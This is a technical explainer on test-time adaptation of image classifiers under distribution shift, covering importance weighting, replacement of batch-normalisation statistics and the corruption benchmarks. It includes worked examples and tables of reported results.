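# Test-time adaptation under distribution shift: normalisation correction and entropy minimisation

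## Distribution shift, batch normalisation and the test-time setting

Test-time adaptation is a family of machine-learning techniques that change a trained model while it is in use, using only the unlabelled inputs it receives. They aim to recover the accuracy a model loses when those inputs differ from its training data. For example, ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, misclassifies 23.9% of test photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*). On copies of the same photographs with added noise, blur, artificial weather or digital damage, its average error is 60.8%, calculated from the accuracies in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020).

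Two remedies dominate the early work. Schneider and colleagues replaced the averages stored in the network with averages computed from the corrupted images. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) also adjusted a small set of parameters to make the network's predictions more confident. Both remedies depend on assumptions about how the test data differ from the training data, and the terms for these differences come from statistics.

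### What can shift

Let $x$ be an image and $y$ its label. The training data come from the source distribution $p_s(x,y)$, and the data the model receives in use come from the target distribution $p_t(x,y)$. Any such joint distribution can be factored as $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024), a survey of more than 400 papers, classifies shifts by which factor changes.

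Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs changes, $p_s(x)\neq p_t(x)$, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, $p_s(y\mid x)=p_t(y\mid x)$. For example, a classifier trained on street scenes in clear weather may have to work in fog, which changes how a bus looks but not its label. Xiao and Snoek report that the large majority of test-time methods address this case.

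*Label shift* means that the class frequencies change while the appearance of each class stays the same: $p_s(y)\neq p_t(y)$ but $p_s(x\mid y)=p_t(x\mid y)$. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. During a pneumonia outbreak, for instance, many more chest X-rays show the disease, but infected lungs look the same as before. Label shift changes the mix of images, as covariate shift does, but it also changes the probability of each label given the image. If patients with pneumonia are twice as likely as those without it to produce a certain murky film, then by Bayes' rule that film has a 2 in 11 chance (18%) of showing pneumonia when 10% of patients have the disease, and a 67% chance when half of them do.

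A change in the labelling rule, called *concept shift*, alters $p(y\mid x)$ but not $p(x)$. For example, a city's transport office might start counting pickups as trucks instead of cars, while its traffic cameras keep sending the same kinds of pictures. The unlabelled pictures contain no information about the new rule, so no method that uses only those pictures can correct for it.

Real shifts can fit more than one definition. Adding noise to every photograph in a test set keeps the class frequencies fixed but changes how each class looks, so it also fits what Xiao and Snoek call conditional shift (same $p(y)$, different $p(x\mid y)$). Researchers mostly call it covariate shift because noise does not change what a picture is of.

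### Importance weighting

Statisticians had a correction for covariate shift well before deep learning. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, was concerned with surveys and designed experiments, in which the observed covariates (the input variables, hence the name) follow a different distribution from those of the whole population. The correction counts each source example more or less heavily according to how common such examples are in the target. Its weight, or importance, is

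$$w(x)=\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}.$$

Let $\ell(x,y)$ be the model's loss on one example. The expected loss on the target, the target risk, is then

$$R_t=\int\sum_y \ell(x,y)\,p(y\mid x)\,p_t(x)\,dx=\int\sum_y \frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\,p(y\mid x)\,p_s(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_s\big[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)\big].$$

The derivation only requires multiplying and dividing by $p_s(x)$. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, used this step to prove that cross-validation (repeatedly testing on held-out portions of the training set) gives an almost unbiased estimate of target risk when each held-out loss is multiplied by its importance weight. The proof holds for any model and any loss, including a count of mistakes.

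In an example with two groups, 80% of source images show daytime scenes and 20% show night scenes, and the target reverses these shares. The classifier gets 5% of day images and 30% of night images wrong in both source and target. Its source error is $0.8\times5\%+0.2\times30\%=10\%$, and its target error is $0.2\times5\%+0.8\times30\%=25\%$, although its error within each group is unchanged. The weights are $0.2/0.8=0.25$ for a day image and $0.8/0.2=4$ for a night image. Weighting the source errors gives the target error without using any target labels, since $0.8\times0.25\times5\%+0.2\times4\times30\%=25\%$.

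Weighting increases variance. The 20 night images among the 100 source images now carry 80% of the total weight, so the effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) is only about 31. More extreme ratios reduce it much further. Sugiyama and colleagues describe weighted training as "rather unstable" for this reason. Raising each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 adds some bias but makes training more stable. In a toy regression with training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs centred on 2, they picked $\lambda$ by weighted cross-validation and got an average test error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation and 0.069 for the best $\lambda$ in hindsight.

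The weighted estimate relies on the labelling rule staying the same. If the rule for night images changed so that the classifier got 40% of them wrong, the true target error would be 33%, but the estimate would still be 25%. Computing the estimate requires the training data, because the weights attach to source examples. It also requires $p_s(x)$ to be above zero wherever $p_t(x)$ is. Otherwise the ratio $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ becomes infinite and there is no source example to weight.

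Corrupted images can fall outside the range of the training inputs, which is a problem for importance weighting. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) states that ordinary weighting works if the range of training inputs matches or contains the range of test inputs, and fails if the test inputs reach beyond it. A distribution of clean photographs gives almost no probability to a heavily noisy one, and no reweighting of clean photographs produces a noisy one. (The assumption of an unchanged labelling rule also has little content here, since $p_s(y\mid x)$ has no meaning for images that never occur in the source. In practice, the label carries over from the clean original.) The paper's proposed extension adds an ordinary classification loss over the uncovered region, which requires labelled examples that a classifier already in use does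 not usually have.

Importance weighting can also lose its effect in deep networks, even where coverage is adequate. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights make a clear difference early in training, but that this effect fades. After enough passes through the data, and for most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256, they could not tell the weighted network from an unweighted one. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that batch normalisation did too. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments on two-dimensional toy data and on small labelled photographs with unbalanced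 classes, and found consistent results.

Shimodaira's analysis suggests a possible reason. He showed that, with enough data, the density ratio is the best weight when the model is misspecified, meaning too simple to express the true relation between input and output, and that equal weights are best when the model can express it. A network big enough to fit every training example rarely has to accept errors on some examples to reduce errors on others, so the weights have little influence. The fading does not affect the day-and-night calculation, which uses weights to estimate the error of a finished classifier, not to train it.

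### Batch normalisation and the other covariate shifts

Inside an image network, each layer produces a set of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, the activations, that record how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the image. Batch normalisation (BN), which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training, is a layer that centres and rescales each channel. For an activation $h$ it computes

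$$\hat h=\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},\qquad h'=\gamma\,\hat h+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the division numerically stable. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current mini-batch, the handful of images that the network processes together, and in convolutional layers they pool every position in every one of those images. The scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are the affine parameters. Gradient descent learns them along with the rest of the network. Setting $\gamma=\sqrt{\sigma^2}$ and $\beta=\mu$ would undo the normalisation (ignoring $\epsilon$), so the layer does not restrict what the network can represent.

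During training, an image's output depends on which other images share its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted a finished model's output to depend only on its input, so after training the layer switches to a fixed mean and variance that represent the whole training set, in practice usually a running average over batches. A finished BN layer therefore holds four numbers per channel. The stored mean and variance, its normalisation statistics, are measured from source activations, while the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are learned by minimising the training loss. Measuring a new mean and variance takes only a batch of unlabelled images, but changing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by gradient descent also requires a loss.

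Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a stored variance of 4, so an activation of 4 normalises to $(4-2)/2=1$. If fog raises the channel's average activation to 6, normalising with the stored statistics gives an average of 2 instead of 0, and the inputs to every later layer are centred differently than in training.

Shimodaira used "covariate shift" for a change in the distribution of a model's inputs. Ioffe and Szegedy extended the term to the inputs of each layer, using *internal covariate shift* for the change in the distribution of later layers' inputs as training updates the earlier layers. This can happen even when the data distribution stays fixed, and it stops when training ends. They proposed that this shift slows training and that BN speeds training up by reducing it.

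Schneider and colleagues study a trained network whose parameters stay fixed. When the test images differ from the training images, the activations inside the network shift and rescale. A footnote distinguishes this from Ioffe and Szegedy's usage and says that the paper provides no evidence for the older claim about training. Schneider and colleagues hypothesise that much of the difference between clean and corrupted images appears inside the network as changed means and variances. One can accept either this hypothesis or Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation of BN without accepting the other, so "shifted activations" is a safer name for the effect at test time.

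### Softmax and entropy

The last layer of a classifier gives a score $z_c$ to each class $c$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Prediction entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c.$$

The entropy of a predicted class distribution is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. The maximum is $\log C$ for $C$ classes, or about 6.9 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet with natural logarithms.

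With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the entropy is 0.83. Doubling the scores changes the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 and lowers the entropy to 0.44. The predicted class stays the same, so the prediction is no more likely to be correct. Because the entropy formula does not use the true label, a deployed model can compute its entropy on any input, but lower entropy does not by itself mean fewer mistakes.

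### Which data, and when

Wang and colleagues sort the ways of fitting a model to a new distribution by the data each one needs.

| Setting | Data for training or retraining | Data for updates during use |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Labelled target data | None |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled source data and unlabelled target data | None |
| Test-time training | Labelled source data | Unlabelled target data |
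| Fully test-time adaptation | None beyond the trained model | Unlabelled target data |

Fine-tuning is ordinary further training of an existing model, and it requires labels for the new images. Domain adaptation needs no target labels, but it needs the source and target data together before the model is deployed. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) calls this problem easier but more restrictive. It is easier because most of the shift is usually in the inputs, so unlabelled target images already reveal most of the target distribution. It is more restrictive because the resulting model works well only on the target it was adapted to.

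Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced test-time training in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. Their network has two branches on top of shared early layers. One branch classifies the object. The other sees a copy of the image rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and predicts the angle, a task that needs no human labelling. Training on source data minimises the sum of the two losses. When a test image arrives, gradient descent adjusts the shared layers to predict that image's rotations better, and the object branch then classifies it. The method needs no target data in advance, but the model must be trained with the second branch from the start.

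Fully test-time adaptation starts from an already trained model, with no access to the training data and no control over how the model was trained. Wang and colleagues argue for this setting because a model's owner may withhold the training data for privacy or profit, and because reprocessing a million images while the model is in use may take too much computation.

Seeing the target images in advance does not always give lower error than adapting at test time. Sun and colleagues compared test-time training with a domain-adaptation method that also used rotation prediction and had the entire unlabelled test set during training. On small photographs under the heaviest corruption, test-time training had the lower error on 13 of 15 corruption types. They attribute this to domain adaptation having to find features that suit both source and target, whereas a model that adapts during use can forget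 the source. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of the two approaches, however, domain adaptation had slightly lower error on the ten-class version of the benchmark (16.7% against 17.5%) and higher error on the hundred-class version (47.0% against 45.0%).

How long an update lasts is a separate choice. *Offline* adaptation works through the whole unlabelled test set, often several times, before making its final predictions. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, classify this as a branch of test-time adaptation, while Xiao and Snoek treat it separately as source-free domain adaptation. *Online* adaptation sees each batch once, as it arrives, and carries the update forward to the next. *Episodic* adaptation resets the model after each image or batch, so predictions on one batch never depend on another. *Continual* adaptation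 continues without a reset while the shift changes, as when a car drives from sunshine into fog and then into darkness.

Sun and colleagues tried several of these. Their standard version is episodic. It takes ten gradient steps on randomly cropped and flipped copies of one image, then resets the parameters. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the updated parameters. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, its accuracy had risen a good deal after 10,000 images and was still rising near the end of the 50,000, so an online score averages early results, when the model has barely adapted, with later ones, when it has adapted for a long time. In another test, they steadily increased the noise over the stream from the mildest level to the most severe. Every method lost accuracy, but the online version lost it more slowly than the same network with frozen parameters.

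### The corruption benchmarks

Much of the evidence on test-time adaptation comes from ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying 15 types of corruption to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, each at five severities, which makes 75 test sets. The types fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
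- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Software generates all the corruptions and varies them somewhat from image to image, so no two photographs get the same fog. Because the files are lightly compressed JPEGs, a "Gaussian noise" image also has a little compression damage. CIFAR-10-C applies the same method to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Researchers often report plain error at severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C.

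For ImageNet-C the usual score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, because some corruptions are simply harder than others:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^5 E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}^f_c.$$

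The mCE is expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by construction. Lower is better. An mCE is easy to misread as an error rate. Suppose there are only two corruptions, and AlexNet averages 90% and 60% error on them while a newer model averages 72% and 30%. The newer model's corruption errors are 80 and 50, so its mCE is 65, but it misclassifies only 51% of the images. The unadapted ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, which corresponds to the 60.8% error rate above.

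A model's mCE can also fall because the model is more accurate on all images, clean ones included. To correct for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each model's error on clean images from its error on corrupted images before dividing by AlexNet's result. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 on this relative mCE, so corruption raises its error slightly more than it raises AlexNet's, even though ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes overall.

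Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the benchmark for networks that stay fixed during the test. They discourage training on the 15 corruptions and supply four extra ones (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. Adaptation departs from this design by letting the model use a run of up to 50,000 images with the same corruption at the same severity. Schneider and colleagues defend this by arguing that a car in a hailstorm or a hospital scanner does produce long runs of similar images, and they ask researchers to report adapted scores next to unadapted ones. That seems reasonable, as long as readers don't treat the two mCE scores as results of the same test. The benchmark's runs are also very convenient for adaptation, because the corruption and its severity stay constant and the classes are balanced.

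## Replacing stored normalisation statistics with those of the test data

The simplest way to adapt a trained network is to replace the means and variances stored in its BN layers with new ones computed on the test images. The weights and the affine parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$ stay the same. *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) proposed this method, called AdaBN. In 2020, three groups applied it to corrupted images at about the same time.

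### AdaBN and its successors

Li and colleagues hypothesised that a network's weights store information about labels, while its BN statistics store information about the domain (the kind of images it sees, such as those from one camera or website). To test the claim about the statistics, they took a network trained on ImageNet and fed it batches of 64 images, each batch drawn from either Caltech-256 or Bing image search results, two collections with the same classes. A linear classifier could identify a batch's collection almost perfectly from the means and variances of a single layer. Both early and late layers showed the difference. The statistics therefore carry information about the domain, but the experiment does not show whether the weights do too. If they do, replacing the statistics alone would not be enough.

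AdaBN runs all the target images through the network, records the mean and variance of every unit, and normalises with those. It needs no labels, gradient steps or tuning. It counts as offline adaptation because the whole target set goes through first. But in the two tasks where Li and colleagues varied the amount of data, a single batch of 64 images was enough to give higher accuracy than the stored statistics.

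Li and colleagues argue that shifting and rescaling can correct for a complicated change in the images, because a network applies the correction in many layers with nonlinear functions in between. The combined effect is indeed highly nonlinear, but it isn't guaranteed to be the right one. On Office-31, a dataset of office object images in three collections, AdaBN raised average accuracy over the six source-target pairs only from 75.5% to 76.7%. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points going from Amazon product pictures to webcam pictures and fell by half a point in the opposite direction.

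The gain was much larger on satellite images. Li and colleagues trained a cloud detector on images from one satellite and tested it on images from two others. Replacing the statistics raised the overlap between predicted and true cloud regions from 39.0% to 64.5% on one and from 14.5% to 29.7% on the other. A different sensor alters the colour and value range of every image, which is close to the kind of change that a new mean and variance can undo.

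*A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes AutoDIAL, which generalises AdaBN by letting target images influence the weights during training as well, and therefore requires target images before deployment. The 2020 papers returned to changing only the statistics of a finished network. Schneider and colleagues came to the idea from domain adaptation. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, noticed that large systems already group their inputs into batches to save computation, so a small sample of the shifted data is available just before each prediction. They recompute the statistics on every batch and use no source statistics.

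Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, interpret the statistics as reflecting an image's style, such as its contrast, rather than its content. In one randomly chosen layer of a ResNet-50, two batches of different clean photographs produced similar statistics. A clean batch and a noisy batch differed more, even when they contained the same photographs. However, the comparison used batches with a random mix of classes, so it is weak evidence about batches in which one class dominates. Schneider and colleagues tell users to shuffle the test images so that the statistics average over classes.

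### The premise

Let $h_s$ be a channel's activation on source images and $h_t$ its activation on target images, with means $\mu_s,\mu_t$ and standard deviations $\sigma_s,\sigma_t$. The correction is exact if

$$\frac{h_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}\ \overset{d}{=}\ \frac{h_s-\mu_s}{\sigma_s},$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". In words, the shift has moved and stretched the distribution of activations and done nothing else to it. Schneider and colleagues state this as a condition: if covariate shift changes only the first and second moments (here the mean and variance) of the activations, normalisation removes it.

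The condition is strict. BN does not correct a corruption that changes the shape of a channel's distribution, for instance by splitting one hump into two, or that changes how channels vary together. Even if the distributions match perfectly across the whole test set, individual images could still be misclassified, since pictures of dogs could end up with the activations that pictures of cats used to have. Burns and Steinhardt later constructed examples in which matching the distributions lowers accuracy. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the condition holds well enough to be useful.

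### Mixing old and new statistics

With only a few test images, the new mean and variance are unreliable. Schneider and colleagues therefore average them with the stored ones. With $n$ test images and a number $N$ that the user chooses, the new values get the weight $\alpha=n/(N+n)$ and the stored ones get the rest. If hats mark values estimated from the test images, the rule is

$$\bar\mu=(1-\alpha)\,\mu_s+\alpha\,\hat\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_s^2+\alpha\,\hat\sigma_t^2.$$

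The pseudo-sample size $N$ gives the source statistics the same weight as $N$ test images. Setting $N=0$ ignores the source statistics, and a very large $N$ gives back the unadapted network.

Suppose a channel has a source mean of 0 and variance of 1, and eight test images give a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. With $N=16$, the source statistics get a weight of $16/(16+8)=2/3$ and the test statistics get 1/3. The mixed mean is $(2/3)\times0+(1/3)\times2=0.667$ and the mixed variance is $(2/3)\times1+(1/3)\times4=2.0$. An activation of 4 normalises to $(4-0.667)/\sqrt{2}=2.36$. It would stay at 4 with source statistics alone and become $(4-2)/2=1$ with only test statistics.

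The mixed variance leaves out the difference between the two means, so it is smaller than the variance of a pooled sample. If 16 images with the first set of statistics were pooled with 8 with the second, this difference would add $(2/3)(1/3)(2-0)^2=0.89$ to the variance. The variance would then be 2.89, and the activation of 4 would become 1.96. The term "pseudo-sample" therefore describes only the weights.

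Schneider and colleagues tried many combinations of $N$ and $n$ on ImageNet-C. These are some of the mCE values for ResNet-50, which scores 76.7 without adaptation:

| Test images $n$ | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | $N=32$ | $N=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 65.0 | 69.4 |
| 64 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 62.4 | 61.7 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 61.9 |

With one test image and $N=1$, source and test statistics are weighted equally, and the network does worse than AlexNet. With $N=16$, the same image improves the score by more than five points. One image can help because it supplies many activations per channel, one for each grid position (12,544 in the first BN layer of a ResNet-50 and 49 in the last ones). Activations at neighbouring positions tend to be similar, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent measurements.

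Schneider and colleagues' Proposition 1 explains the trade-off. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For two normal distributions on a line, its square is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations, so in the example the squared distance between source and target is $2^2+1^2=5$. The proposition gives a lower and an upper bound on the expected squared distance between the mixed statistics and the true target statistics. The lower bound is

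$$L=\left(\sigma_t-\sqrt{\frac{N\sigma_s^2+(n-1)\sigma_t^2}{N+n}}\right)^2+\frac{N^2(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}{(N+n)^2}+\frac{n\,\sigma_t^2}{(N+n)^2}.$$

The first term is the error in the standard deviation. The second is the pull towards the outdated source mean, and it grows with $N$. The last is the sampling noise in the test mean, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. A good $N$ is large enough to damp the noise but not so large that it preserves the shift. Minimising just the two terms for the mean gives

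$$N=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2},$$

so a channel that has shifted far needs a small $N$, and one that has barely moved needs a large one. In the worked example this is $4/4=1$, and $N=16$ is much too cautious: $L$ is 0.49 at $N=1$ and 2.25 at $N=16$. For a channel with variance 1 whose mean has moved by only 0.2, the same formula gives $N=25$. A ResNet-50 has more than 26,000 BN channels, and the rule applies one $N$ to all of them.

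The proposition is more useful for explaining the trade-off than for choosing $N$. It assumes independent draws from a normal distribution and ignores the structure of the network, and Schneider and colleagues claim only a qualitative match with their results. In the formula for the mean, the best $N$ doesn't depend on $n$, but in their experiments on ResNet-50 it rose from 16 with one test image to 128 with 64. They picked $N$ by testing on the four extra corruptions of ImageNet-C. They recommend values between 8 and 128 when there are fewer than 32 test images, and suggest starting with $N=0$ when there are 100 or more.

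In the last row of the table, giving the source statistics some weight still helps by half a point at 512 images, when sampling noise should be small. If the premise held exactly, the source statistics should add almost nothing at that size. This small effect suggests that the target mean and variance are not quite ideal for the later layers.

### Results on corrupted images

Computing new statistics from all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2. Schneider and colleagues then tested all 25 pretrained models with BN in torchvision, a standard software library, using 2,000 images at a time and no source statistics. Every family of models improved, typically by about 10 points. Networks already trained for robustness improved too. The mCE of AugMix, which trains on blends of altered copies of each photograph, fell from 65.3 to 51.0, and that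 of the best network they tested fell from 44.5 to 38.0.

The other groups got similar results with less data. Nado and colleagues reached an mCE of 60.28 with their own ResNet-50 and batches of 100. Benz and colleagues used one batch of 32 random images per corruption and severity to raise ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%. Tent, which also trains $\gamma$ and $\beta$, improves results further. Predictions don't have to depend on the other images in the batch. When Nado and colleagues kept the statistics of the first batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches, performance fell only marginally.

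Schneider and colleagues report that ResNet-50's error is 23.9% on clean photographs, 60.8% on corrupted ones, and 49.3% on corrupted ones after adaptation. Adaptation therefore recovers 11.5 of the 36.9 points lost, or about a third, so their conclusion that differences in mean and variance can mostly explain the loss looks too strong. However, heavy corruption also destroys detail that no classifier could recover, so the fair comparison is with the best achievable accuracy, which nobody knows for ImageNet-C.

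To estimate how much accuracy could be recovered on CIFAR-10-C, Benz and colleagues trained networks on the corruptions themselves. With Gaussian noise at severity 3, ResNet-20, a small network, classifies 33.4% of images correctly using its stored statistics and 62.3% using those of the test data. The same architecture trained on that noise reaches 87.6%. The noisy images evidently still contained enough information to reach that accuracy, and replacing the statistics closed slightly more than half of the gap between 33.4% and 87.6%.

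Replacing the statistics lowers accuracy when the network already does almost as well as one trained on the corruption. On images with changed brightness, the same ResNet-20 was within about a point of the network trained on brightness changes, and new statistics lowered its accuracy from 90.4% to 82.6%. It also lost accuracy on snow and JPEG compression. Estimating the statistics from 32 images lowers accuracy somewhat whether or not there is any shift to correct. Schneider and colleagues saw improvement on all 15 corruptions, but they used a larger network and the full test sets.

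Benz and colleagues also replaced the mean and the variance separately. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 37.2% with only the mean replaced and to 34.2% with only the variance replaced, although replacing both raised it by nearly 10 points. On CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-20 did best with only the variance replaced (79.3%, against 73.0% for both and 68.2% for neither). They have no explanation for the difference, which casts a little doubt on the premise, since the premise implies that replacing both should always be best.

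The choice of layers also matters. On CIFAR-10-C, replacing the statistics in the first third of the layers gave most of the benefit, and replacing them in the last third did almost nothing. Nado and colleagues replaced only the last BN layer's statistics and got worse results than with the stored ones throughout. Distortions in early layers apparently build up through the network, so a correction at the end comes too late.

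In Schneider and colleagues' tests on corrupted images, adapting BN worked better than replacing it with methods that store no averages from training. They trained one ResNet-50 with GroupNorm, which normalises groups of channels within each image, and another with Fixup, which sets the initial weights so that a network can train without normalisation layers. Neither adapts to the test set. GroupNorm scored 72.4 and Fixup 72.0 (lower is better), compared with 76.7 for the unadapted BN network and 62.2 for the adapted one. Schneider and colleagues infer that networks without BN suffer the same internal shift, but that the parameters absorb it, and these are harder to correct than stored statistics.

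### Estimating error from the size of the shift

The distance between the source and test statistics also roughly indicates how badly a model performs. For every corruption and severity, Schneider and colleagues computed the Wasserstein distance between the source statistics and those of the corrupted data, scaled it by the source variance so that channels with large values would not dominate, and averaged it over the layers. Error rates rose with this distance, almost linearly within each of the benchmark's four families of corruption.

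They therefore fitted a line to the five severities of one extra corruption per family and used it to predict the errors on the others. These are the results for the unadapted ResNet-50:

| Family | True average error | Predicted average error | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 73.3% | 69.7% | 5.8 points |
| Digital | 54.4% | 52.0% | 7.0 points |
| Blur | 64.9% | 54.5% | 11.0 points |
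| Weather | 53.9% | 42.9% | 11.2 points |

The average prediction was too low in all four families, which is the dangerous direction. Fitting the line also requires labelled images of at least one similar corruption, and the user has to know which family the new corruption belongs to. The distance seems useful as a warning that something has changed, but its predictions are too inaccurate to replace labels.

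The same distance also correlates with the error that remains after adaptation. Corruptions that started further from the source are still harder after the means and variances are matched, so this correction does not remove the whole problem.

### Where the gain disappears

Schneider and colleagues tested the method on several other versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 is a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original. The new statistics didn't help there, as one would expect when there is no systematic shift to correct. The error rose with small batches and approached the unadapted level with larger ones. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong, and the error stayed above 99% on it. Schneider and colleagues suspect that the network has learned the wrong features for such images, which a change of scale can't repair.

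Three other test sets gave mixed results. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions. ObjectNet shows everyday objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds. For the third, Schneider and colleagues shuffled ImageNet-C so that each batch contained many corruptions and severities. The table gives ResNet-50's error rates:

| Test set | BN, stored statistics | BN, test statistics | GroupNorm | Fixup |
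|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 63.8% | 59.9% | 61.2% | 65.0% |
| ObjectNet | 78.2% | 76.0% | 70.8% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet-C, shuffled | 61.1% | 60.9% | 57.3% | 56.8% |

The shuffled set contains the same kinds of corrupted images as the ordinary one, yet nearly all of the benefit is gone, because statistics computed over a mixture of corruptions don't fit the images in it. Take the channel from the fog example, with a stored mean of 2 and variance of 4, and suppose that fog raises its average to 6 while another corruption lowers it to −2. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is again 2, so subtracting it corrects neither shift. The distance between the two groups also raises the variance from 4 to 20. After normalisation, the foggy images average 0.89 and the others −0.89, and the differences within each group are less than half the size they would be if each group were normalised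 separately.

Nado and colleagues got a better result from a similar test. With batches of 500 and up to 19 types of corruption at once, the batch statistics still beat the stored ones, although by less than with one corruption at a time. They present this mainly as a calibration result, whereas Schneider and colleagues measured error, and the two groups mixed the corruptions slightly differently, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Together, though, they give little reason to expect a large gain in accuracy on mixed data.

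Pretraining on very large image collections can also remove the benefit. Replacing the statistics improves a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7 mCE. The same architecture pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images improves only from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger version gets worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues found that the replacement also worsened both accuracy and calibration for Noisy Student, a network trained with 300 million extra images. They suggest that such a collection already contains many images resembling the corrupted ones, so the stored statistics are better than those from a small test batch.

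That may be right, but the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Schneider and colleagues also tested networks from SimCLRv2, which first trains on ImageNet without labels and then fine-tunes with them. New statistics improved its ResNet-50 from 72.4 to 68.0 but made its ResNet-152 slightly worse, from 63.7 to 64.2. An ordinary ResNet-152 improved from 69.3 to 58.0. The images came from ImageNet in both cases, so something about how the network learned must matter as well. (Many current large models use layer normalisation, which has no stored statistics to replace.)

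Benz and colleagues found that replacing the stored statistics with those of the test data made the network less robust to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause errors.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct on 80% of the images to which it gives a top probability of 80%. Nado and colleagues were at least as interested in calibration as in accuracy, because networks tend to stay overconfident when their inputs shift. They used two measures, and lower is better on both. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the bins. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.

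On CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, batch statistics improved the calibration of single networks under shift. They also improved it on advertising-click data, where Nado and colleagues simulated a shift by randomising a growing share of the input features. The researchers argue that a shift pushes activations outside the range the later layers received in training, where the network can be confident without justification. Batch statistics bring the activations back into that range. The network then makes slightly less confident predictions, and at any given confidence it is right more often.

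The one exception was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. Batch statistics worsened its ECE on ImageNet-C even though they improved its accuracy and Brier score. Nado and colleagues think the number of bins may be the cause. ECE also has a more basic weakness, since a useless model that gives every class the same probability and is right at chance level has a perfect ECE.

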